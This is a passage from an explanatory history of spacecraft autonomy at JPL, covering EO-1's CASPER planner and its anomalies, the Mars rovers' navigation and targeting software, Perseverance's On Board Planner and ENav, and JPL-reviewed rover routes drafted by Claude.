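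Before a new version could fly, it had to run without an identified failure for a simulated year on workstations, a month on single-board computers that used the satellite's operating system, and a week on the flight testbeds. The team also wrote a safety monitor that did not use the models in CASPER or the executive. It checked the output commands and flagged any that broke a safety rule. The monitor was the better safeguard against errors in the models, at least where the engineers had thought of the relevant rule.

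### Thirteen years in orbit

The first autonomous follow-up observation came in March 2004. By 14 May the software had passed four kinds of flight test five times each, and in November it became EO-1's main operations system. By July 2005, JPL had counted about 25 anomalies, four of which resulted in lost images. The most common cause was an incorrect model of the satellite.

*Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005) describes several of these. In July 2004 the satellite failed to start sending its images to a ground station. The executive's model required the transmitter to have the right voltage and current before it could be switched on, but those readings were valid only once the transmitter was on. The testbed had no transmitter, and its simulator always supplied the "on" values, so every test had passed. Operators started the transmission by hand.

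In January 2005 operators manually switched on the transmitter for an unscheduled contact. CASPER's model allowed the transmitter to go only from off to on or from on to off. CASPER therefore deleted the next scheduled contact, which would have turned on a transmitter that was already on. The operators later switched the transmitter off, which removed the conflict, but CASPER did not restore the contact because adding it so close to its start time was too risky.

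The layers did help in an earlier case. A bug in the flight software's clock code made it look as if the satellite had failed to load an image for analysis. CASPER had already committed to the first analysis, but the executive blocked it. CASPER then removed a second analysis, due an hour later. The image had loaded correctly, so the safeguards cancelled useful work because of a false alarm, with no danger to the satellite.

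EO-1's annual operating cost fell from $3.6 million in fiscal year 2005 to $1.6 million in 2006, and its mission manager at Goddard, Dan Mandl, attributed about $1 million of the saving to the software. This $1 million is the firmest figure for the software's value. JPL also claimed in its report a more than hundredfold increase in science for each unit of data sent to Earth, because the satellite could reduce 97,350 megabytes of images of volcanoes, ice and floods to 837. That ratio measures how much data the software left out, and it equals a gain in science only if the omitted data was worthless. The report's estimate of $113 million in savings over five years is weaker still, because it consists mostly of an assumed tenfold increase in the value of images priced at $1,000 each.

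JPL gives the mission's final totals as 67,104 images, 1,470 runs of an onboard science scenario and 257 detections that triggered a response. The satellite therefore seldom chose a target from its own images. The software mostly scheduled requests from elsewhere, including 5,971 images for a network that linked EO-1 to other sensors. SpaceRef's *How AI Captured a Volcano's Changing Lava Lake* reports that when Ethiopia's Erta Ale volcano erupted in January 2017, an alert from another satellite had already led the software to photograph it, and the pictures were on the ground by the time scientists needed them.

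Doyle had forecast that in 2005 onboard software would pick out much of the data sent to Earth. EO-1 showed that this was feasible, but only on one satellite and for a small share of its images.

### How the rovers drove and chose rocks

On Mars, the delay in communication made some autonomy useful from the start. Operators could plan a safe path for Spirit or Opportunity only as far as they could see in the latest images. To go farther in the same sol, the rovers used navigation software called GESTALT, which Mark Maimone, Larry Matthies and others at JPL had developed. It worked in short steps:

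1. Two cameras side by side photographed the ground. The software matched points between the two images and calculated their distance from how far they shifted, much as a person's two eyes judge depth.
2. It put these points on a grid and fitted a flat surface to each patch the size of the rover. Steep or rough patches, and those with rocks too high for the wheels, got poor scores.
3. It compared a set of possible arcs, weighing the safety of the ground against progress toward the goal.
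4. The rover drove a short distance along the best arc, stopped and took new pictures.

The rovers drove much more slowly with GESTALT than along a path that operators had checked, because the calculations ran on a 20-megahertz processor. GESTALT also considered only the ground nearby, so a large obstacle could trap a rover. In 2006 JPL added Field D*, a route planner from Carnegie Mellon University that used a larger map. Neither program could distinguish firm ground from soft sand by the shape of the terrain. Opportunity got stuck in sand for about five weeks in 2005, and Spirit got stuck permanently in 2009.

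After a drive, scientists had to wait for pictures of the new location before they could pick a rock to study, which could delay their work by a sol. Tara Estlin's group at JPL wrote AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) to make a first choice on board. It searched a wide-angle image for the outlines of rocks, measured properties such as size, shape and brightness, and ranked the rocks by criteria that scientists had set. Then it pointed an instrument with a narrower field of view at the highest-ranked one.

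The group designed AEGIS for two of Opportunity's instruments, but one, an infrared spectrometer, failed before the software was ready. Opportunity began using AEGIS with its color camera in 2010. Curiosity began using it in 2016 with a laser instrument that vaporizes small spots of rock to determine their composition. *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Amini, Azari and colleagues, 2020) reports that AEGIS hit the outcrops scientists wanted over 93% of the time, against 24% for blind targeting, in which the laser fires in a preset direction. This is a large improvement on what the rover could otherwise have done right after a drive, but it does not show that AEGIS chooses targets as well as scientists looking at images.

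### The Mission Data System

GESTALT and AEGIS each added one ability to a conventional rover. The Mission Data System, which JPL began in 1998 with Robert Rasmussen as chief architect, was supposed to replace the whole structure of flight software and the accompanying ground software. Projects would share one framework built around states, such as a temperature or a rover's position. An operator would set a goal, such as keeping an instrument between 10 and 20 degrees until 2 p.m., instead of sending a command to turn a heater on at noon. The software would then estimate the temperature and control the heater to meet the goal.

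JPL tried the Mission Data System on research rovers and intended it for the mission that became Curiosity, but the project instead built on flight software from earlier Mars missions. That choice is understandable because the system would have changed how engineers specified, tested and operated everything on the rover, whereas a project could test AEGIS and turn it off if it failed.

### Why successful software spread slowly

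Rasmussen, Doyle and Glenn Reeves, who had led Pathfinder's software team, were among Amini's 21 co-authors on the paper. The group wrote it for the survey that sets priorities for NASA's planetary science, and they blamed institutions more than technology for the slow progress.

Their first barrier, which the Mission Data System met, is that NASA rates new technology on a nine-step readiness scale suited to things engineers can test separately, such as a detector or an engine. Autonomy affects the whole spacecraft and the people who run it, so a project can't adopt it fully in small steps. The second is a culture in which teams competing for missions prefer designs that have flown before, even when autonomy might lower the risk. The third is poor coordination between the parts of NASA that fund technology and those that fly missions.

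NASA accepted autonomy when a mission was impossible without it. Deep Impact's impactor had to hit a comet about 7 km wide at 10 km per second, and nobody could work out the comet's exact shape and orbit beforehand, so the spacecraft steered itself. NASA was much less willing to accept autonomy that would only improve a mission. Amini and colleagues calculate that NASA could have saved $480 million over ten years if it had operated its science missions 20% more efficiently. The 20% is an assumption, and they ask for an independent study of the real savings.

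Project managers still had good reasons for caution. NASA had flown successful missions for decades with little autonomy, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge. A manager who adopts new software risks the current mission, while much of the benefit may go to later ones. A lost planetary spacecraft can take years to replace. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) add in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* that autonomous software has to behave well in a wide and often poorly defined range of circumstances. Engineers cannot fully reproduce the conditions of space on the ground, and tests in orbit are expensive and can cause damage.

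EO-1's record supports both sides. Its software worked for years and cut costs, though few missions copied it. But its anomalies were mild partly because the satellite was close to Earth and in contact several times a day, so operators could start a transmission themselves after it had failed. The same error would matter more on a spacecraft in contact with Earth only once a week. Amini and colleagues propose that NASA try out autonomy on every mission that has already met its main goals, which answers much of this concern. EO-1 had reached that stage when it received the Autonomous Sciencecraft, and so had Opportunity and Curiosity when they began using AEGIS.

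### The argument over verifying planners

Such trials build confidence, but they cannot cover every plan a planner might produce. Chien (2022), in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, asks whether formal methods, which include model checking and static analysis, could do better. He notes that even the space shuttle's very carefully checked software still had about 0.1 errors per thousand lines. At that rate, the Autonomous Sciencecraft's 100,000 or so lines would have contained about ten. Testing can never show that the last error is gone, and expert reviews take too much labor as programs grow.

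Yet most of the effort on the autonomous systems that Chien surveys went into testing and reviews. Apart from cases such as the model checking of the Remote Agent and Curiosity, formal methods mostly meant static analysis. He gives four reasons:

- **Specification.** To prove that a planner produces only valid plans, engineers need a formal description of its model, its algorithm and what counts as valid. Writing these takes great effort, and they may contain errors themselves.
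- **Representation.** Space missions combine geometry, continuously changing resources and several scales of time, which formal tools handle poorly.
- **Tractability.** The number of cases to search can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so a complete search is often impossible.
- **Expertise.** Few engineers can build a model that is both faithful to the software and small enough to check. Curiosity's project had world-class experts to do it.

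Chien still considers formal methods essential for the future. The failures on EO-1 suggest that specification is the hardest of the four problems. A proof that every plan obeyed the model would have missed the transmitter error, because the model itself was wrong. A realistic testbed, or telemetry from the satellite, was more likely to reveal it.

Mission assurance is the work of giving everyone involved good grounds for confidence in a mission. In a 2023 review of more than two decades of JPL's research, Martin Feather and Alessandro Pinto of JPL argued that established assurance practices had been applied relatively little to autonomous systems, and that autonomy called for new techniques. Feather had worked on one such technique with Ben Smith and Terry Huntsberger. Their paper *A Formal Model for Assurance Case Development and Efficient Testing* (2019) proposed combining large numbers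 of automated tests with an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about a system's safety to the evidence for it. In *Software Assurance of Autonomous Spacecraft Control* (2020), Smith, Feather and colleagues built an assurance case for planning software that JPL was adding to a CubeSat (a very small satellite) already in orbit. They chose this project partly because the satellite and the experiment were small enough to make the attempt manageable.

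## Perseverance's planner and current work, 2021 to 2026

The rover Perseverance landed on Mars in February 2021 and spent its first two and a half years on the same kind of fixed schedule as every earlier Mars rover. A master sequence set when the rover woke, started each activity and went back to sleep. Operators could not know exactly how long an activity would take or how cold the rover would be, so they allowed extra time and energy for everything. When a drive ended early, the rover stayed awake and idle until the next item in the sequence.

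Dan Gaines and others at JPL measured this waste on Curiosity in a 2016 case study. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) summarizes their finding that activities used, on average, 28% less than the plan had set aside for them. Also in 2016, JPL began work on software that would let a rover adjust its own schedule. That software, the On Board Planner, has controlled Perseverance since 5 October 2023.

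### Scheduling on a slow processor

Operators still decide what the rover should do. They send a list of up to 100 activities, each with a priority, a range of times when it may run, and any conditions it depends on. They also set limits, such as the lowest charge the battery may reach. The planner then builds a schedule:

1. It takes the activity with the highest priority that it has not yet considered.
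2. It finds the times that would satisfy the activity's conditions without conflicting with anything already in the schedule.
3. It checks whether the rover could warm the necessary parts and stay awake long enough without draining the battery too far.
4. If it finds a suitable time, it puts the activity there and goes on to the next one. It never moves an activity to make room for another.

The last step makes the planner fast but sometimes produces poor schedules. Suppose a photograph could be taken at 10 a.m. or 2 p.m., and a lower-priority drive could start only at 10. If the planner schedules the photograph at 10, it will leave out the drive, even though both would fit with the photograph at 2. EO-1's planner, CASPER, could have moved the photograph. Operators can avoid some of these cases because they know the order in which the planner considers activities.

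JPL accepted this because Perseverance's main processor runs at 133 megahertz and the planner has to share it with the rest of the flight software. *Onboard Scheduling and Execution for an Autonomous Europa Lander Mission* reports that a desktop processor from 2016 was over 1,000 times faster.

A second program, the plan controller, carries out the schedule. It can start an activity sooner if the previous one ends early, or delay it if the previous one runs long or a motor is still too cold. If the delay gets too long, the controller returns the activity to the planner, which looks for another time. The planner also makes a new schedule when the rover wakes, when an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected, and about once an hour while the rover is awake. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports an average of 16 revisions a day.

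Each revision takes time to calculate, so an activity due to start immediately could already be late when the new schedule is ready. The planner therefore adds nothing new to the period just ahead, which it leaves to the controller. JPL's researchers found a way to vary the length of this period according to how long the calculation would probably take, but they kept it fixed because the gain did not justify writing and testing the extra code.

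Sleep and heating are the hardest parts of the schedule. Perseverance uses more power when awake than its generator supplies, so the planner schedules naps during the day. Motors and some instruments must be warm before use. Warming them takes longer on cold mornings, though two activities that use the same part can share the heating. To reduce computation, the planner treats the temperature as constant within each 10-minute interval. An earlier version searched for the right heating time by repeated approximation. The team replaced that search with a table, which guaranteed that the calculation would finish.

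### When an activity fails

Unlike a fixed sequence, a planner can move activities, so operators must specify which ones depend on others. They can require that an earlier activity succeeded, or only that it finished, successfully or not. A looser condition, "finished or not scheduled," also allows for an earlier activity that never ran.

Parjan and Gaines describe a test with five activities, modeled on the way engineers would schedule a drive. The test engineer sent a command that made the first one fail:

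| Activity | What it required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | Failed, on the engineer's command |
| B | Nothing | Unaffected |
| C | A succeeded and B finished | Dropped from the schedule |
| D | C finished or not scheduled | Could still run |
| E | D finished or not scheduled | Could still run |

If D had required C to finish, the failure of A would have removed D too. The looser condition kept D and E from running before C and prevented one failure from ending the whole sol's work. Operators have to choose the right condition, though. For example, a drive that depends on an arm being safely stowed should not go ahead just because the stowing never took place.

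Another test covered conditions that refer to an activity missing from the current plan and the two before it. The software treats any such condition as false, even the condition that the missing activity was "not scheduled," which is literally true. A mistaken reference can therefore stop an activity from running but cannot let it run by accident, which seems safer.

### Testing and rollout

The test team did most of its work on the first release in spring 2022, when Perseverance had been on Mars for over a year. It therefore had a large stock of real plans from the same spacecraft, which the Remote Agent's team never had. The engineers converted plans from sols 100 to 600 into the new format and ran them in simulation with the planner in control.

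The engineers testing the planner tried out each case on a simpler program first, then did most of the testing on simulated hardware that ran six times faster than real time. When they needed more realism, they used a testbed with two real rover computers but no motors. The planner's wider team also had a nearly identical copy of Perseverance on Earth. The campaign's 32 groups of tests, which JPL calls verification activities, covered 154 requirements.

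The team found and resolved 57 anomalies. Engineers either corrected the software and repeated the test or gave operators a rule for avoiding the problem. Several of the critical anomalies involved heating, which required the planner to work with the rover's separate temperature software and plan for periods when the rover was asleep.

Covering every requirement is limited evidence, because small differences in temperature or timing can lead to a different schedule, and each revision multiplies the possibilities. Chien (2025) says in *Trusted AI on Mars* that the team relied more on tests of individual functions, and less on tests of whole scenarios, than the EO-1 team had. The developers also used static analysis, coding rules from Curiosity, and tools that look for memory errors as a program runs. They showed that each part of the scheduling calculation had a limit, so the calculation must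 end. None of this proves that the planner always makes a sensible schedule, and Chien lists most of the analysis under informal methods.

The mission introduced the planner gradually. Engineers rehearsed with it on the copy of the rover in July and November 2022. From February to May 2023, they went through it with the scientists every week, and between May and July they tried its basic functions three times on Perseverance itself. A final rehearsal on Earth followed in August. By the time the planner took over, more than 150 people had completed a seven-session course on working with it.

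The first release could save energy only for later sols, and about 20% of the savings was wasted because the battery had reached its charging limit. A second release let the rover use the energy the same sol, on optional activities that operators had added to the list. *Simple Planner* (Hazelrig, 2025) dates the last of the planned functions to May 2024.

### Two years of results

By 25 September 2025 the planner had run 384 plans covering 656 sols. It had revised the schedule 10,688 times and carried out 11,864 activities for operators. During those activities the rover drove 17.4 km and took more than 105,000 images. Chien reports very few anomalies in flight. Perseverance went back to fixed schedules only when the Sun came between Earth and Mars and interrupted communication, never because of a fault in the planner. This record is better evidence of reliability than the test campaign because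 it includes conditions that nobody chose for a test.

The amount of extra science the rover did is harder to establish. In an informal count covering more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96% of the optional activities succeeded, which added about 7.7% to the activities in the main plans. The rover also often ended a plan with energy to spare, so it needed fewer sols just to recharge and could start its next task earlier. Chien considers this effect more valuable, but the count leaves it out. One early drive went 70 meters farther than predicted and freed a sol for other work.

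The planner also improved some measurements. SHERLOC, an instrument that searches for organic compounds, works best within a certain temperature range. Under fixed schedules, the rover often heated it too much because operators had planned for colder conditions. The planner can start the heating later on a warm day, or start the measurement as soon as the instrument is ready.

Two accounts of the results came out in October 2026. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover's* (2026) reported a paper's finding that the planner had raised science productivity by more than 10%. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) write in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* that idle time has fallen significantly. A 10% gain is plausible if one adds the sols saved on recharging to Chien's 7.7%. It is less than half of the 28% under-run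 on Curiosity, though the two percentages measure different things. Some of the evidence comes from people who built the planner.

In July 2024 Perseverance drilled a sample from a rock named Cheyava Falls that may preserve signs of ancient microbial life. Scientists chose the rock, and the planner scheduled the drilling and the observations that led up to it.

### How Perseverance drives itself

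Perseverance's other large gain in autonomy came from its driving software, ENav (Enhanced Autonomous Navigation). Olivier Toupet and Masahiro Ono developed it at JPL with colleagues including Mark Maimone, who had helped develop GESTALT for the earlier rovers. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), Perseverance used ENav for about 90% of 32.1 km of driving, and the software increased the average distance driven per day about tenfold. Curiosity did about 6% of its driving autonomously.

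Much of the difference comes from Perseverance not having to stop every short distance to take new pictures, as the older rovers did. It has an extra chip for processing images, with circuits that engineers can configure for one kind of calculation. *Simulation for Planetary Robotic Perception and Autonomy* (2026) notes that the rover processes images and plans its path while driving.

ENav also chooses paths in two stages, first ranking many possible paths with a quick estimate and then running a much slower safety check on the best ones until one passes. The check calculates the worst positions the wheels and body could take along the path, allowing for some slip. ENav can therefore use paths that GESTALT would have rejected because of a tall rock, if the rock would pass safely between the wheels.

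JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* gives Perseverance's longest drive as 411.7 meters, on 19 June 2025, and reports that the rover's systems should last until at least 2031. On 11 October 2026 Perseverance passed Opportunity's record for distance driven on another world. It had driven just over 45 km in less than six years, while Opportunity took more than 14 to set the record.

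### Routes planned by Claude

ENav finds a path around nearby obstacles, but people on Earth normally choose the overall route. They mark it with waypoints, fixed locations where the rover takes up its next instructions, usually no more than 100 meters apart. In December 2025, JPL gave this task to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for two drives. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes them as the first AI-planned drives on another world.

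Claude worked from satellite images of Mars and ground slope data. It identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. It also wrote the commands in a language that JPL uses for its rovers. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Claude built the route in ten-meter segments, then criticized and revised its own work.

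To make sure the commands were compatible with the flight software, JPL's engineers ran them through a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. They also reviewed the route and made small changes. Ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow passage more clearly, so the engineers divided that part of the route into smaller segments. JPL's statement that the route needed no input from human planners is therefore true only of the first draft.

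Perseverance drove 210 meters on 8 December and 246 meters on 10 December. Claude had no part in either drive after the commands were sent. The rover's software tracked its position and steered it around obstacles between waypoints, so a route that looked safe from orbit did not have to be perfect.

Two successful drives on human-reviewed routes show that a general-purpose model can draft a usable route, but they provide little evidence of how often it would draft a bad one. The immediate benefit is less work for engineers, who expected Claude to halve the time needed to plan a route, according to Anthropic. People and a simulator can also check each route before the rover receives it, which avoids the hardest problem in verifying a large AI model for flight.

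### Satellites, icy moons and fewer staff

Steve Chien's group has returned to the idea behind EO-1, with much faster reactions. In a method called dynamic targeting, a satellite takes an image of the area ahead along its orbit, analyzes it and points its instrument before it passes over the area, instead of waiting for its next pass. The group first tested this in 2025 with the companies Ubotica and Open Cosmos on CogniSAT-6, a small commercial satellite, which looked for clouds ahead so that it could avoid photographing them. A 2026 paper by the group adds data from weather satellites in much higher orbits, which can see farther ahead.

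Another project links many spacecraft so that a detection by one can prompt another to make an observation. Its first flights were in fall 2024, and Chien planned for up to 50 spacecraft and other assets over three years. JPL also developed CADRE, a lunar demonstration in which several small rovers plan and explore together. Its developers include Gregg Rabideau, who worked on Perseverance's planner. In 2026, JPL tested ERNEST, a prototype rover for steep ground, in the desert.

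The most demanding plans are for the icy moons of Jupiter and Saturn. JPL has studied a lander for Jupiter's moon Europa. The lander would be out of direct contact with Earth for half of each 85-hour orbit Europa makes around Jupiter. Radiation and limited power could end the mission within months, so the lander could not stop and wait for instructions after every problem. Its planner would compare the likely scientific value of different actions, whereas Perseverance's planner follows priorities that people have set. In 2022 the team tested the whole sampling process on a glacier in Alaska, using hardware representative of the lander's. JPL also tested a snake-like robot for Saturn's moon Enceladus on a Canadian glacier in 2022 and 2023. Both the lander and the robot remain concepts.

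JPL has been doing this work with a shrinking staff. It laid off about 530 employees in February 2024, about 325 that November and about 550 in October 2025. The team that drives Perseverance and operates its arm lost staff in the first round, and had to recover while preparing for steeper ground at the rim of Jezero Crater. Specialized software is especially vulnerable to such losses. Chien's talk lists five people who worked on the planner's flight software and nine who worked on its testing, and Gaines is on both lists.
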